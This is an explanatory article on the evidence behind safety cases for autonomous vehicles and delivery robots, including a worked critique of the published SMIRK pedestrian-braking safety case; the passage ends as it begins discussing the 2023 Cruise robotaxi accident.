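# The evidence behind safety cases for autonomous vehicles and robots

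## What a safety case is and what evidence it uses

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write safety cases for chemical plants, railways, nuclear reactors, military aircraft and, more recently, autonomous vehicles and robots. British regulators required them for hazardous chemical sites in the 1980s and for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988. The practice spread among developers of self-driving vehicles after 2020, when the American standards organisation UL published UL 4600, a safety case standard for autonomous products. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, describe safety cases as best practice in that industry since then. Both work for Edge Case Research, which helped write UL 4600, so they are not neutral on this point.

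A safety case has three parts. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the robot stops within one metre". Evidence is a document, record or result offered in support of a claim. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence gives grounds to believe the claim. Authors usually start with one large claim and divide it into smaller ones until they have evidence that bears directly on each.

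The reasoning in a safety case is mostly inductive, as Wagner and Carlan point out, so true premises give some support for the conclusion without guaranteeing it. *An extended systematic literature review on provision of evidence for safety certification* (Nair, de la Vara and colleagues, 2014) defines safety evidence with the same caution, as information that contributes to "developing confidence" in safe operation. Nair and colleagues argue that nobody can expect proof that a large system is safe.

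A safety case argues that a system meets a threshold for acceptable safety, but where that threshold should lie is a separate dispute that no test can settle. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) puts the definition of "sufficiently safe" beside the top claim and assumes that somebody else has already settled it, because it depends on law, ethics and how people perceive risks from machines.

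### A delivery robot, from the top claim to the documents

Suppose a small company wants to deliver groceries in one town using wheeled robots that travel along the pavement. *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* (Streeter, 2026) describes how Serve Robotics, an American operator of such robots, prepares for a new city. Serve's staff identify hazards, test the robot in controlled conditions, decide how much risk they will accept, and continue monitoring after deployment. Streeter is the firm's head of safety and gives no results, so the article is a guide to what documents such a company would hold, not evidence that Serve's robots are safe.

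The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* advises naming the operating concept in the top claim, because a claim without one is weaker and easier to misread. So instead of "The robot is safe," the company writes: "The robot is acceptably safe to deliver goods on the town's mapped pavements, in daylight, at up to 6 km/h, without snow or ice, and with a remote supervisor on duty." The conditions in which the robot is meant to work are called its operational design domain (ODD). They limit what the evidence has to cover, but they also require the company to keep its robots indoors when it snows.

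Hawkins and colleagues divide the top claim for an autonomous system in two: safety inside the defined operating conditions, and safety when the system finds itself outside them. Inside, the argument runs over hazards, a hazard being a state of the system that can lead to harm in some foreseeable conditions. For the delivery robot a first version might look like this:

- Claim 1: The company's hazard list covers the foreseeable ways in which the robot can hurt someone. Document: hazard analysis report.
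- Claim 2: The robot does not run into pedestrians.
  - Claim 2.1: From 6 km/h, the robot stops within one metre of the point where a person comes into view. Document: stopping-distance acceptance test report.
  - Claim 2.2: No single fault in the brake controller disables the brakes. Document: compliance assessment of the brake controller.
  - Claim 2.3: Every robot leaves the depot with clean sensors and working brakes. Document: daily inspection record.
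  - Claim 2.4: The robot detects pedestrians of every size and posture, wheelchair users and small children included. Document: none yet.
- Claim 3: When conditions leave the operational design domain, the robot stops somewhere harmless and calls its supervisor. Document: log of the supervised street trial.

Whether Claim 2.1 holds depends heavily on the conditions. According to Streeter, Serve matches its robots' braking to that of pedestrians and cyclists, at roughly 0.5 g, or 4.9 metres per second squared. A robot at 6 km/h covers 1.67 metres each second. Its braking distance, the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, is 0.28 metres. If sensing and computing take 0.3 seconds (an assumed figure), the robot travels another 0.50 metres before braking starts, for a total of 0.78 metres, which is about 20 centimetres less than the claim allows.

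On wet leaves the tyres might provide only 0.2 g of braking. The braking distance would then grow to 0.71 metres and the total to 1.21, and the robot would fail. The top claim excludes only snow and ice, so it covers wet leaves. A test report from a dry car park could be accurate and still leave the claim unproven for much of the autumn. The company can test on wet leaves, lower the speed, or narrow the claim.

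### Drawing the argument

Most authors who draw such arguments as diagrams use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, publishes its current definition, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A rectangle, called a goal, contains a claim. A circle, called a solution, refers to an item of evidence. The author may put a parallelogram, called a strategy, between a goal and its sub-goals to explain briefly how the goal follows from them, for instance "argument over all hazards on the list".

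Other shapes show the argument's conditions. A context box would hold the robot's operational design domain. An oval marked "A" holds an assumption, which SCSC defines as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", and an oval marked "J" holds a justification for a choice the author has made. A hollow diamond under a goal marks it as undeveloped. Claim 2.4 would have one because the company has nothing to support it. Safety engineers call this kind of missing knowledge an assurance deficit.

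Arrows with solid heads run from a goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to its context. The diagram may not contain loops, so no claim can end up supporting itself. A goal must be a full sentence that can be true or false, while a solution must be a noun phrase, because a document on its own is not a claim. A solution's circle can therefore contain "Stopping-distance test report" but not "Tests show that the robot is safe", which states a conclusion instead of naming the evidence.

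SCSC acknowledges that drawing an argument in the notation does not make it true. The diagram does help readers see which step to challenge. The Ministry of Defence warns that a poorly made diagram can give an unrealistic impression of rigour.

### Six kinds of evidence

The documents under the delivery robot's claims are of different kinds, and one more kind, the audit, will be needed shortly.

A safety analysis is a systematic study, on paper or in a model, of how harm could occur. A fault tree, for example, works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Standards compliance is a record that a product, or the work that went into it, meets the clauses of a published standard. An acceptance test has a pass criterion fixed in advance, and a customer, an assessor or an authority relies on it to accept the system. *SLR on Evidence Classification,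 Structuring and Assessment for Safety* (Nair, de la Vara and colleagues, 2012) ties acceptance tests to the customer's requirements in its glossary of evidence types, but a vehicle on a public road must often satisfy a regulator.

An audit checks whether an organisation's processes meet stated criteria and whether its people follow them. An inspection directly examines a particular item, such as a vehicle, an installation or a piece of code, against a checklist or specification. The distinction matters because an auditor can read a company's maintenance procedure without learning the condition of any particular robot's brakes, though the glossary and many engineers use "audit" to mean an inspection by an independent party. An operational record is data from systems in use: distance covered, collisions, near misses, faults, repairs, and the reports that operators must send to authorities.

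| Kind of evidence | What it observes | Claims it can support | Typical weakness | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety analysis | A description or model of the system | Which hazards exist, what causes them, which safeguards they call for | Misses causes that nobody thought of; the model may differ from the machine | The developer's safety engineers |
| Standards compliance | Designs and work records, clause by clause | The developer used recognised methods against the hazards in the standard's scope | Leaves out hazards beyond that scope | The developer, often with an independent assessor |
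| Acceptance test | Behaviour in a few chosen conditions | The system meets a stated criterion in those conditions | Real conditions vary more; developers can tune a system to a known test | The developer or a test laboratory, sometimes before a customer or authority |
| Audit | Procedures, records, interviews with staff | The organisation has the processes it describes and follows them | Covers a sample; a sound process can still yield an unsafe product | Internal auditors, an outside firm or an authority |
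| Inspection | One vehicle, site or piece of code | This item matches its specification on this date | Tells little about other items or later dates | Technicians, independent inspectors or an authority |
| Operational record | Systems in real use | How often events occur; whether earlier assumptions hold | Arrives after people have met the risk; rare harms need a great deal of data | The operator, and authorities that collect reports |

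As the last column shows, much of this material comes from the developer or operator, who also wants the system approved. The material may still be accurate, but that interest is why regulators and insurers care who else has seen it.

Operational records can expose mistaken assumptions in a safety analysis, though it may take a collision to do so. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, a page from a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, quotes Kashani of Serve Robotics on a collision in the West Town district of Chicago. The firm's robots rely on three internal sensors as well as cameras, and if one sensor fails, the others usually catch the failure. In West Town, all three failed at once. A safety analysis that multiplies three small failure probabilities assumes that the failures are independent. If each sensor misses an obstacle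 once in a thousand times and the misses are independent, all three will miss it once in a billion times. But a single condition that defeats all three sensors could raise that rate to nearly one in a thousand.

### How the list of evidence has changed

The 2014 review by Nair and colleagues is still the fullest attempt to classify safety evidence. They started with nearly 5,000 publications from 1990 to 2012, kept 218, and extracted 49 basic types of evidence from eight fields, including aviation, railways, cars and robotics. Safety analysis is the most common kind of evidence. Descriptions of the causes of hazards and results of risk analysis each appear in 111 of the 218 studies (51%). Records of a system's past service appear in 12%, inspection results in 7% and acceptance test results in 4%.

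The taxonomy is a good list of evidence types but a weak guide to their value, because these percentages measure how often researchers wrote about each type. Acceptance tests, for example, are routine for the people who run them and may give academics less to publish. An earlier version of the review, Nair and de la Vara's *Classification, Structuring, and Assessment of Evidence For Safety*, covered 171 studies and found that 70% had no validation in real projects, with practitioners or on project data.

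Standards compliance is not among the 49 types because Nair and colleagues define safety evidence partly by its use in showing that a system fulfils a standard. Under that definition, compliance is what the evidence is meant to show. In a safety case, compliance is itself one piece of evidence for a claim about safety.

Twelve years later, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies and sorted the evidence into seven families: empirical tests, comparisons with a baseline, quantitative risk models, expert judgement, formal (mathematical) verification, data from operation, and mechanistic evidence, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. Some of this evidence is in the older list under different names. Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, is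 new among the empirical tests, and mechanistic evidence has no counterpart in the older list.

The larger change is in how long evidence stays valid. A report on a mechanical brake stays relevant until the brake is altered or wears out. A developer may retrain the network that recognises pedestrians every few weeks, and earlier test results may no longer apply to the new version. For this reason, Lee and colleagues list recency among the qualities that evidence must have, along with independence, coverage, reproducibility and representativeness. But no more than a tenth of the studies they reviewed connect claims to monitoring in operation. Their main concern is generative AI, where a system's abilities often become known only after training. A pavement robot has a narrower job and a firmer specification, but its perception software also changes after developers have gathered the evidence.

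### Product and process, direct and backing

Two distinctions apply to all these lists. The first is between product evidence and process evidence. Product evidence concerns the system's hazards, design, behaviour in tests and service record. Process evidence concerns the work that produced and maintains the system, including plans, reviews, training records and change procedures. Nair and de la Vara report that the literature has generally concluded that a safety case needs both.

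Process evidence, which concerns how a system was developed, is often weaker than evidence about the system itself, because careful people following good procedures sometimes still build dangerous machines. The Ministry of Defence ranks the ways of linking evidence to a claim, with formal proof and repeatable measurement first, then statistical estimates, then independent review, and finally indirect appeals to "process followed, staff competence". Process evidence still matters for software, especially software that has learned from data, because testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs. How the developers worked is part of the reason to trust the software's behaviour on the rest.

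The second distinction is between evidence that supports a claim directly and backing evidence, which shows that other evidence can be trusted. The stopping-distance report supports claim 2.1 directly. Its backing evidence is the documents showing that the speed sensor was calibrated, that the test engineer knew how to run the trial, and that the test robot used the software version that now runs on the fleet. The usual examples of backing evidence are tool qualification (a demonstration that a measuring instrument, simulator or compiler gives correct results), records of staff competence, and version control.

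Poor version control can invalidate an entire safety case. Suppose the company tested version 4.2 and has since installed 4.3, which takes 0.5 seconds instead of 0.3 to react. The stopping distance on dry ground rises from 0.78 to 1.12 metres, and claim 2.1 is false for every robot on the street. The test report is still correct for version 4.2, so the company would find the problem only if its records linked the report to that version and showed which version the fleet was running.

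GSN lets authors mark a point in the diagram with a small black square, called an assurance claim point, and attach a separate argument for why a reader should have confidence in that step. Hawkins and colleagues put one on the hazard list, because the rest of the argument can be no better than the list. Backing evidence may need backing of its own, such as a check on the person who calibrated a sensor, and at some point the authors have to stop and rely on judgement.

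Process evidence is not the same as backing. Suppose the company claims that its remote supervisors answer every call from a robot by following a set procedure. An audit of the control room supports this claim directly, because the claim is about a process. The calibration result for the speed sensor serves only as backing, even though it is a measurement of a physical object.

### What the main standards ask for

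Five documents come up again and again in safety cases for automated vehicles.

- ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions of a car's electrical and electronic systems; it asks developers to analyse those hazards, match the rigour of the work to the risk, and compile the results in a safety case.
- ISO 21448 covers harm when nothing has broken, because a sensor or algorithm was not good enough for the situation or a person misused the system in a foreseeable way; it asks developers to find the conditions that trigger such failures and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.
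- ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles; it asks for safety requirements on the component, control over the data used to train and test it, and an argument that it meets those requirements.
- ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the automated driving system as a whole; it sets out steps for designing, verifying and validating a vehicle that drives itself.
- UL 4600 covers the safety case; it asks for a complete argument, an independent assessment, and safety performance indicators, which are measures that warn when a claim may have become false.

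The four ISO documents are written for road vehicles, so the maker of a pavement robot could at most borrow from them. UL 4600 is easier to apply to other machines because it doesn't prescribe a technology or a test. Wagner and Carlan describe it as a source of prompts of the form "Have you considered this?"

Standards for robots fill only part of the gap. *Physical Safety in Collisions Between Robots and Pedestrians*, which simulates impacts between a person-carrying robot and models of a walking adult and a child, notes that safety requirements for service robots mostly protect the user and often leave out passers-by. For a delivery robot, nearly everyone at risk is a passer-by. Guidance on autonomy is also new. SCSC (2022) acknowledges that the objectives in its *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* have a much stronger basis in theory than in practice, and does not yet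 regard them as proven through use. Even an honest record of compliance with such guidance can therefore rest on unproven objectives.

### Why a file of compliant documents is not a safety case

Many companies would rather hand over a folder of completed and signed hazard analyses, certificates, test reports and audit findings. Lee and colleagues reconstruct the argument that such a folder relies on: the system follows our framework, no system that follows the framework poses an unacceptable risk, therefore this system does not. The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on the second premise, and a company can submit the folder without stating or defending that premise.

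The GRASP Lab page also carries an operator's explanation of how a delivery robot had an accident at a bus shelter: muted light had made the glass hard for the sensors to detect, and a remote operator had chosen a path through the shelter. The invented company's folder could leave the same hazard unaddressed. Only its hazard analysis mentions glass in poor light. The acceptance test used an opaque dummy, and the street trial took place in a bright June. The compliance assessment covers faults in the brake controller, which had none, and the daily inspection found clean sensors. All five documents are correct, and a reviewer who checks them one at a time will pass them all, but none shows that the robot can detect glass in poor light.

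If the company had drawn the argument as a diagram, the listed hazard would have needed a claim, and the diagram would have shown that no document supported it. The folder's size makes the problem worse, because a large body of unstructured evidence can obscure the argument it should support, as Nair and de la Vara note. But if the analysts had never thought of glass, the diagram would have had no unsupported claim and would have looked complete. The Ministry of Defence makes the same point about all arguments built from the top down, saying that reviewers find it harder to notice what is missing than to check what is there.

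## A complete published safety case: the SMIRK pedestrian braking system

Most developers keep their safety cases confidential, so outsiders can seldom trace a claim to a test result. SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator, is an exception. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the safety case for its pedestrian-recognition component. The code, trained model, test reports and 185 gigabytes of labelled images are also public. The researchers, from the Swedish research institute RISE and several engineering firms, built SMIRK as a demonstrator and stress that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.

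Their account gives one reason why such openness is rare. The industrial partners were highly reluctant to be named anywhere that might suggest liability, and the group found that legal discussions can stall a project completely. The group therefore removed most of the record of which partner had done what. Readers can still learn about the missed pedestrians, but they can learn little about the people who did the work, which is process evidence an assessor would normally want.

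In SMIRK, a radar tracks objects ahead of the car. When an object is less than four seconds from a collision, the software sends the latest camera image to a neural network that looks for a pedestrian. If the network finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few simple rules reject physically impossible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes at full force. The safety case covers the two networks and the logic around them, but not the radar or the brakes.

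### AMLAS and its six stages

The group followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work on a machine-learning component into six stages that run alongside its development. Each stage has an argument template, drawn as a Goal Structuring Notation diagram with blanks for the engineers' own documents. The stage ends when the engineers have filled the blanks, and the six completed diagrams form the component's safety case. The engineers may also return to earlier stages, for example to collect more data or rewrite a requirement after a failed test in stage 5.

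AMLAS calls for 34 artefacts, its word for documents, data sets and the model. Each of its six stages has one argument template and one finished argument, which make up twelve of the 34. The other 22 contain the information those arguments rely on.

| Stage | What the engineers must show | Artefacts besides the template and the argument | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which system safety requirements fall on the component | System safety requirements; operating environment; system description; component description; requirements allocated to the component | 7 |
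| 2. Requirements | The machine-learning requirements preserve the intent of the allocated ones | Machine-learning safety requirements; results of validating them | 4 |
| 3. Data | The data are good enough to train and test the model | Data requirements; justification report; development data; internal test data; verification data; generation log; validation results | 9 |
| 4. Model learning | The developers built the model in a sound way | Development log; the model; internal test results | 5 |
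| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data that played no part in training | Verification log; verification results | 4 |
| 6. Deployment | The requirements still hold once the model runs inside the system | Operational scenarios; integration test results; log of erroneous behaviour | 5 |

Data management has the most artefacts because the data partly replace the specification used in ordinary software. Nobody writes a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. The network learns one from examples, so a kind of person missing from the examples is in effect missing from the specification.

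Stage 1 of the argument assumes that the earlier hazard analysis assigned the right safety requirements to the component. Borg and colleagues support this assumption with the results of a hazard workshop that all the partners attended. Under AMLAS, the proof belongs in the safety case for the whole vehicle, so a complete AMLAS safety case covers only one component.

### Following one requirement down

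SMIRK's only system safety requirement is that it shall start emergency braking "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The workshop participants identified two hazards, one for each way of violating this requirement. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the group call ghost braking. This can be fatal too, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

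The group derived two machine-learning requirements from these hazards. The component must identify pedestrians whenever the radar reports less than four seconds to collision, and it must reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data. The second requirement differs from the hazard it is meant to address. The hazard is braking for things that are not pedestrians, but the requirement covers things that look unlike the training images. That includes a person in unusual clothes, and the test results show that this difference matters.

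Ten requirements follow in more detail, six for performance and four for robustness. The main performance threshold, 93% accuracy within 80 metres, comes from an example that Hawkins and colleagues included in the AMLAS guidance only for clarification. Borg and colleagues report that they validated the figure for SMIRK, first in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests. They do not derive it from an acceptable number of missed pedestrians.

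*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a later account of AMLAS, uses stop signs to show how such a derivation could work. The engineers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are tolerable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. Dividing that number by the number of signs the car will meet over that distance gives an acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera captures each sign in many frames, so the frame rate and the decision software determine how many frames the detector must get right. Paterson and colleagues arrive at 95% of frames within 80 metres, but they do not show the arithmetic, and they list the choice of precise metrics among the method's open questions.

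The robustness requirements cover the full operating domain and pedestrians of any upright pose, size and appearance. The first draft omitted the requirements for size and appearance. Reviewers found the gap in a formal inspection, in which each read the document alone from an assigned point of view before meeting to compare findings. The inspection record serves as the evidence that the requirements are valid.

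### The data

Borg and colleagues wrote twenty data requirements under four headings that AMLAS prescribes: relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. One relevance requirement is that every image containing people shows exactly one pedestrian. For completeness, the images must include every distance from 10 to 100 metres. For accuracy, the box drawn around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. A matrix links the data requirements to the machine-learning requirements they support, so a reader can see which of the latter would lose support if the images failed a data requirement.

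The group then generated the images in the simulator. They ran each of eight human figures from its catalogue through 616 scripted scenarios, varying speed, angle, distance and direction, for 4,928 scenarios in total. They also moved five geometric shapes (a sphere, a cube, a cone, a pyramid and a cylinder) across the road in 20 scenarios each, to represent objects that should not trigger the brakes.

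They divided the data by figure, so that no figure appears in more than one set:

- The development data show a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes, a woman in business casual clothes, and the cylinder.
- The internal test data show a woman in casual clothes, a man in business casual clothes, the sphere and the cone.
- The verification data show a woman in business clothes, a child, a male construction worker, the cube and the pyramid.

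This split is stricter than a random one because the people in the final test don't appear in the training data. It also means that the model learned what people look like from three adults. To check the dataset's balance, the group compared its figures with Swedish accident statistics. Children make up 12.5% of the data and 12% of pedestrian deaths, men 50% and 57%, and women 37.5% and 31%. The proportions match well, but one boy represents all children, and the catalogue has no girls or female road workers.

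### The model and its second opinion

The pedestrian detector is YOLOv5s, a freely available network with about 7.5 million parameters that draws boxes around objects and gives each box a confidence score. Semcon, one of the engineering firms, led the training with support from RISE. The developers counted a box as a pedestrian if its score was above 0.448, a threshold that kept false positives to the required 0.1% of images on part of the development data. On the internal test data, which had new people and new shapes, the false positive rate was 0.42%, so the model failed the requirement.

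The second network, an autoencoder, is meant to correct this. It compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Because it was trained only on pedestrians, it rebuilds them well and other things badly, so a large rebuilding error suggests that the image is out of distribution (unlike the training data). SMIRK rejects any object whose error exceeds a fixed threshold. The method proved unreliable at close range, where training images were scarce, so the group switched it off for objects nearer than 10 metres.

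### The test on held-out data

Engineers from Infotiv, a firm that had not helped train the model, led the verification. They tested the model on 208,884 images, of which 202,712 contained a pedestrian.

| Requirement | Threshold | Detector alone | With the second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
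| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The model also had to place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position, and its largest error was 12.8 centimetres. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement.

That conclusion does not hold for the last row of the table. The requirement is that in 99% of five-frame sequences, the component must miss no pedestrian in more than one frame. The test allowed up to 3% of sequences to fail. The observed failure rate of 2.3% therefore passes the test but exceeds the requirement's 1% limit. The second network is the cause, since the detector alone stays far below 1%. An assessor with only the summary would see a pass, but anyone can find the discrepancy because the requirement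 and the raw counts are public.

The first row, however, understates the model's performance because the denominator for its percentages is all images within 80 metres, including those that show only a cube or a pyramid. The complete component finds the pedestrian in 98.0% of the images that contain one.

The second network removed 307 false positives within 80 metres but caused the component to miss another 2,762 pedestrians. The percentages below, calculated from the published counts, are the shares of each subgroup's pedestrian images, at all distances, in which the component missed the person.

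| Group | Detector alone | With the second network |
|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Woman | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Child | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Construction worker | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Running (any figure) | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Walking (any figure) | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| At the edge of the image | 16.0% | 21.9% |

Within 80 metres, the component detects the child in 99.4% of images, although the developers trained it on no children. The child looks like the worst case among the three figures, but Borg and colleagues found that nearly all the misses occur beyond 80 metres, where the child covers only a few pixels and the requirements do not apply.

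The construction worker is a more serious problem. Of the 2,762 extra misses, 2,546 are of him, all within 50 metres. Each figure walked through the same scenarios, so the worker appears in about a third of the pedestrian images at that range, or about 29,000 images. The complete component therefore misses him in nearly 9% of close images, while the requirement allows 7% overall. The component still meets the requirement because it misses the woman and the child much less often. The group ran a separate check on the child, because they considered the child the most troublesome case, but not on the worker.

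The likely reason is his clothes. The autoencoder was trained on three people in casual or business dress, and a man in work gear resembles them least. As the second machine-learning requirement describes, it rejected input unlike the training data, but that input was a pedestrian whom a car may well meet on a country road.

Detection is worst for people partly outside the image, but they barely affect the totals because they appear in only 1,031 images, about half a percent of the set. Borg and colleagues record this weakness in the log of erroneous behaviour, as AMLAS prescribes.

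### From images to braking

The group ran the whole system in the simulator to test whether the car brakes, which none of these figures measures. Six features of a pedestrian scenario, such as the person's appearance, speed and angle of crossing, give 2,430 combinations. The group chose 25 that together include every pair of values from two different features, and picked 13 scenarios with geometric shapes in the same way. It then repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10% in their numerical values.

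SMIRK passed every test. It braked for the pedestrian at the first possible moment in all 25 scenarios and never braked for a shape. The slowest image took 51.6 milliseconds to process, well under the 100 milliseconds that the processing-time requirement allows.

Even so, the car hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 runs. In one, a person 15 metres ahead moved towards the car, which was travelling at 11 metres per second and had slowed to 3.1 metres per second when it struck. In the other, a person started 20 metres ahead and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second (58 km/h) and struck at 15.99 metres per second. Both runs count as passes because the criterion is that SMIRK starts to brake. The second collision may be weak evidence about the network, since even perfect detection cannot help when the person is already too close. But Borg and colleagues do not explain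 why the same brakes slowed the car by about 8 metres per second in the first run and by almost nothing in the second.

Counting errors image by image can also make the system look worse than it is. In image tests, a detection is correct only if the area shared by the predicted box and the true box is at least half the area they cover together. A box around a pedestrian's upper body may therefore count as a false positive, even though braking would still be the right response. After the second network had rejected all the shapes, every remaining false positive within 80 metres was a badly fitting box around a real person.

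For the construction worker, the error is probably in the opposite direction. Once SMIRK's autoencoder rejects an object, the object stays rejected whatever later images contain. If the detector overlooks someone, it can still detect them in the next image a tenth of a second later, but the car will not brake at all for a person the autoencoder has wrongly rejected. A 9% miss rate per image could therefore mean no braking in about one encounter in eleven, though this estimate is rough because rejections probably cluster at certain angles and distances.

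The system tests could easily have missed a fault of that size. Four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios involve the worker, and their randomised copies bring the total to eight runs. If SMIRK failed to brake for him in one encounter out of eleven, it would still pass all eight nearly half the time. Supporting a claim about braking for road workers would take many more runs, and a tester would see the need for them from the image-level results.

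### The limits the authors report

Borg and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator limits the variety of negative examples, the images from which a network learns what is not a pedestrian. Real footage is full of signposts, animals, shadows and rubbish, but in the simulator nothing appears unless somebody has scripted it, and the background hardly varies apart from drifting clouds. Only about 2% of the development images contain no pedestrian, and most of those show empty road. The group had to add the cylinder before the network could tell people from simple shapes at all. The evidence against ghost braking therefore covers only spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids.

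The simulated radar has a similar weakness. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature, and every shape has the signature of a simple sphere. Judging whether a radar signature is realistic takes a sensor expert, whereas a person can judge a picture by eye. The group acknowledge that better signatures might have changed the system results.

Their second warning is about the terms used for detection errors. Team members struggled with the idea that a detected pedestrian could be a false positive, and the group spent considerable time agreeing on terms. They decided to use "false positive" only for the model and "ghost braking" for the car. The requirement counts false positives per image because the usual false positive rate is undefined for a detector of this kind. Calculating that rate would require a count of true negatives, and every empty patch of every image is a true negative.

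Choosing the final model involved a trade-off that its test results do not show. Training produces many candidate models, which are ranked by a scoring formula. The formula supplied with YOLOv5 gives 90% of the weight to an average over ten levels of overlap, most of them strict, so it favors tightly drawn boxes. Borg and colleagues replaced it with a score at the single, lenient level of one half, because a simpler measure is easier for an assessor to interpret. That seems a reasonable choice for braking. But they could also have rewarded equal performance across sexes or body sizes, which might have led to a different model.

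### What the narrow domain does to the top claim

The top claim is that the pedestrian recognition component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined operating domain. That domain is a single-lane asphalt road with clear markings, running through open green fields, on a clear day with the sun overhead. The car travels at up to 70 km/h with its headlights off and its sensors clean. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

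The group chose these ideal conditions so that they could finish a safety case, and it was still large. The claim excludes two people walking together, anyone who stumbles, changes direction or lies in the road, and all evening driving. For a real car, the claim would hold on very few journeys, and the safety case would also need an argument for how the car detects that it is outside these conditions.

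SMIRK offers little there, partly because of a design decision. The group first fed the whole camera image to the autoencoder, which showed promise in detecting nightfall and heavy fog. But a small object changes the whole image so little that the network could not reject the shapes. The group then used only the area around the detected object, which solved that problem but left out the wider view.

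The argument also depends on a human driver. SMIRK is a driver assistance system, and in the deployment argument, the safe response when the second network rejects an image is to leave braking to the driver. The hazard workshop also rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because a driver is present. In a driverless vehicle nobody could take over, so the trade of 307 false positives for 2,762 missed pedestrians would need a new justification even if the measurements stayed the same.

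### Work since 2022

AMLAS, the method behind SMIRK's safety case, has since been revised. The 2025 version has 36 artefacts instead of 34. Paterson and colleagues rebuilt the deployment stage around a log of assumptions about the hardware, software libraries and inputs the model will meet in use, together with an argument that monitoring will catch violations of those assumptions. They also want verification data to include extra examples of realistic but difficult situations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. SMIRK's verification images came from the same scripts as its training images, with different figures walking through them, so they would count as a mild test today.

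Paterson and colleagues welcome the SMIRK case as an independent trial of their method, AMLAS. They also cite a comparable published argument for a wildfire detection system, which centers on the same two hazards, missing a real emergency and reporting a false one. Hawkins, who co-wrote AMLAS, led that work, so it is not a second independent trial.

Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, object that AMLAS evidence takes a great deal of work to produce, that the method concentrates on development and deals poorly with systems that keep learning in use, and that engineers have few tools to automate it. The researchers, from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, propose their own framework, so they have an interest in finding fault with AMLAS. But SMIRK supports at least their first objection, because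 it took a two-year project to produce a safety case for one component on an empty road.

Several groups have extended the approach to other components. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the AMLAS stages to software that learns by trial and error, using the example of a vehicle that must reach a goal and avoid an obstacle. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) applies such argument patterns to another object detector and adds confidence values that link the safety case to evidence from the model and from operation. Such a method might have drawn attention to the results for the construction worker, which are hidden in an average.

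Safety cases are harder to make for the newest driving systems. SMIRK's evidence depends on a component with one narrow job, and testers could compare each of its outputs with a correct answer. Chen and colleagues' case study concerns end-to-end driving, in which a single AI system turns sensor data into driving decisions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), which cites the SMIRK work, deals with models that combine vision, language and action. Such systems may have no separate pedestrian detector for which engineers could set a 93% threshold. Engineers would then have to get more of their evidence from tests of the whole vehicle, each of which costs more and covers less than a component test.

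## Safety analyses: what the Cruise robotaxi accident of 2023 showed

The SMIRK group identified its hazards in a workshop, but engineers can also choose from several more systematic kinds of safety analysis. An accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows why the choice matters. A driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors, ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, even though nothing in the car had broken.

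### Four kinds of analysis

Car makers usually begin with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), the method in ISO 26262. Analysts list the ways a function could malfunction, combine each with driving situations, and rate every combination on three scales. Severity (S0 to S3) is how badly someone could be hurt, exposure (E0 to E4) is how often the situation arises, and controllability (C0 to C3) is how hard it would be for the driver or others to prevent the harm. If no rating is zero, the sum of the three ratings determines the level of rigour the standard requires. A sum of 10 means level D, the strictest, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and a lower sum means ordinary quality management. The result is a table of rated hazards, with a safety goal for each serious one. It supports the claim that the developer has found the hazards and matched the effort to the risk.

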